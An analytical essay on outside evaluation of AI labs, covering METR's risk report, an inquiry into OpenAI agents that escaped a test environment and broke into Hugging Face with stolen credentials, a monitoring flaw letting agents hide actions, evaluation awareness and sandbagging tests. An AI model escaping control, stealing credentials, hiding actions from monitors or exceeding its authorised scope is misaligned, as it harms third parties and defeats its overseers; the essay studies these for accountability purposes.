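In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence about how the companies control their agents, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary.

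METR organised its six main findings around means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covers the harmful actions agents could take, and "motive" covers why they might try. An agent that has the skill to copy itself but no opportunity to do so is less of an immediate danger than one with both, a difference that a single capability score would not show.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an exercise that did not depend on how a model behaves when it suspects a test. A red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to start a "rogue AI deployment" without anyone noticing. A rogue deployment is, roughly, a set of AI agents running inside a company but outside its control. A weakness that a person finds is real even if the current model would never use it. If the person finds nothing, however, a more capable model might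 still succeed.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which confidential evidence METR published. This probably persuaded them to share more, but the public may not have seen the most embarrassing evidence. The four companies chose to take part, so companies with weaker controls may have stayed away, and the findings may not represent the whole industry.

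### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

METR's next inquiry began with an actual failure in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee working for METR to investigate on its premises. They took no payment from OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

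METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Spending 30 seconds on each would take one person about 580 hours. The three investigators had six days, which gave them 180 hours in total at ten hours a day, and they also had to interview staff and study the agents' reasoning. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the analysis these AI readers produced was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

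The inquiry is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they didn't do. If an AI assistant finds a message in which the attackers discuss stolen credentials, a person can read it and confirm that it exists. But if the assistant reports that no agent ever discussed a particular subject, a person would have to read everything to confirm it.

beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reposted part of the investigators' report. At the top of that report, the investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, rather than OpenAI's.

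In another pilot that summer, METR and Redwood accepted worse terms. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

CNA reported in October that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

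The pilot found real problems, so it was useful to OpenAI and probably to the public. It was much less useful as reassurance, because outsiders reading the summary could learn that the monitoring system used to have serious faults, but had only OpenAI's word that the company had fixed them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and give them ongoing "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

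OpenAI had let outsiders test its models for years. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported giving testers both early versions of o3 and the version it planned to release. It had also given some testers models with fewer safeguards and let others read the models' reasoning. The new agreements add access to internal data, source code and researchers, though each assessor gets only some of this.

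| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but within that one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
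| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's terms are the easiest to judge because the nonprofit published them in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says it will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and will use AEF-1 to report its working conditions.

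OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before the public uses it. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings, so the company's overseers will have better information than the public.

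Apollo's terms are better on one important point. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

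The evaluators' freedom to discuss missing material has varied a great deal in a few months.

| Work at OpenAI | What readers can learn about omissions |
|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | METR identified any redactions that were important to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo's assessment | Apollo can explain how redactions and unconfirmed statements affect its conclusions |
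| Transluce's assessment | Transluce can report refused access and any restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Critics objected mainly that this is far from employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She wants evaluators to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots".

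An evaluator who doesn't know that a failed test exists can't ask for its results. An employee might mention it in conversation, but may be less willing to if they need the company's approval to speak to an evaluator. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. It wanted to survey many kinds of misbehaviour and establish the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less extensive than this proposal.

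The assessors' own description of their access matches the critics'. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek a formal statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote that the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

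This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, and METR may learn more from one large training run than from a hurried look at everything. But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of ongoing access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi thinks the programme may satisfy the accord but not Altman's earlier, much stronger promise, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention.

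The Mother Jones article argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Few audits of confidential information would meet that standard, since financial auditors and security testers also work under restrictions. It is more useful to ask whether a restriction lets the company hide a bad result. A ban on publishing results about internal models can do that, while a requirement to use OpenAI's laptops probably doesn't.

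Goodfire fits the label "independent assessor" least well. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but if Goodfire might accept a later offer, it still has a reason to please OpenAI.

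Anthropic's programme, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, promises more than OpenAI's assessments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers that, as thezvi points out. But Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture still raises the conflict of interest described earlier, and the two companies can't be compared fairly until the evaluators report their findings and say what each company refused to show them.

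OpenAI's arrangements seem to fall between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. They provide a good deal of confidential information, but only on selected subjects, and they leave out most of the company's decision-making.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it.

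OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

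In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that news reports date to 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within the company's norms. Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking details of new model designs to the news site The Information.

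OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the letter covered, and denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that it would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

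Neither account settles the matter. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, though it may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers know what they did, but they have an interest in how others see it. Both accounts could be partly true, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company wants done.

The dismissals matter for outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators depend on employees to point out what they have missed, and employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, as the three researchers asked.

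The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit outside auditors. The first fear proved wrong, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. The second has some support, because Balesni later wrote that in his final week he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman's promise should already have covered. If so, the limits were under discussion before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have been their original cause.

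### Who paid for FrontierMath?

An earlier dispute shows that a developer's funding of a test can damage trust even without evidence of cheating. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the test. In January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the company's role.

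Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it had withheld a separate set of problems from OpenAI.

Epoch AI kept back some FrontierMath problems, which was a good protection because it allowed a check that didn't rely on anyone's promise. On the benchmark's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro later did no better on the problems shared with OpenAI than on those kept back. That can't rule out misuse of the shared problems for the original o3 score, but it counts against the broader suspicion that access to them inflated scores across the benchmark.

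When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's original figure could still have been correct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed. But readers who had just learned about the undisclosed funding were less likely to accept such explanations.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was not necessarily a mistake, since hard mathematical problems are expensive to write and the money may have made the test much better. Epoch AI could have avoided much of the damage by naming OpenAI as the funder and explaining its access before anyone published a score.

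### When an evaluator declines to conclude

Apollo Research gave a different sign of independence when, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Anthropic had given Apollo early versions shortly before release. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no new examples of extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo declined because it judged that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take too long.

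Apollo declined to report that it had found nothing seriously wrong, although this was true and Anthropic could have quoted it as reassurance. By declining, Apollo told readers that the clean result was weak evidence.

An evaluator's results are more valuable if it is willing to decline to give a result in some cases. Suppose it tests 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. In each group, 40 models recognise the test and behave perfectly. Of the other 60 in each group, 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones pass.

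| What the evaluator does with the models that recognise the test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Belief in safety after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them | 97 | 46 | 68% |
| Declines to judge them | 57 | 6 | 90% |

This improvement disadvantages the developer, because many safe models get no verdict. If the developer releases a model without a verdict, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, readers learn that the evaluator was honest but still don't know whether the model is safe. Requiring a verdict before release would give the developer a reason to allow more time for evaluation, but it would also put pressure on the evaluator to reach one.

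Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but Apollo found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples. OpenAI cites this in its playbook as an example of good reporting because readers get both the reassuring score and the reason to doubt it. However, people who read only a headline about the result may see just the score.

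### Do findings against the company's interest deserve more trust?

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unfavourable results like this one are easier to believe than good scores from the same laboratory.

Even so, shelving the model was partly in OpenAI's interest. The company had spent the summer explaining why its agents had attacked other organisations, and another escape by a newly released model could have harmed it far more than cancelling a launch. A company mainly worried about its reputation might therefore have made the same decision as a careful one.

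The decision also reveals little about the models that OpenAI did release. Suppose a careful company shelves 90% of models with alarming results, while a careless one shelves only the 30% whose problems are too embarrassing to ignore. If each has had ten such models, the careful company has almost certainly shelved at least one, but there is a 97% chance that the careless company has too. Someone who started out undecided between the two, and learned only that a company had shelved at least one model, should be about 51% confident that it is the careful one.

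The same caution applies to the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them publish a summary that made its safeguards look bad. But a company may be more willing to admit problems it has already fixed, so the published cases may differ from the ones that remain secret.

To learn more from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would need to know how many other versions OpenAI considered releasing, what the same tests found about each, and which ones it released anyway. An embedded assessor with access to release decisions could find this out. OpenAI has said that a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, will include information on how evaluation results affect those decisions.
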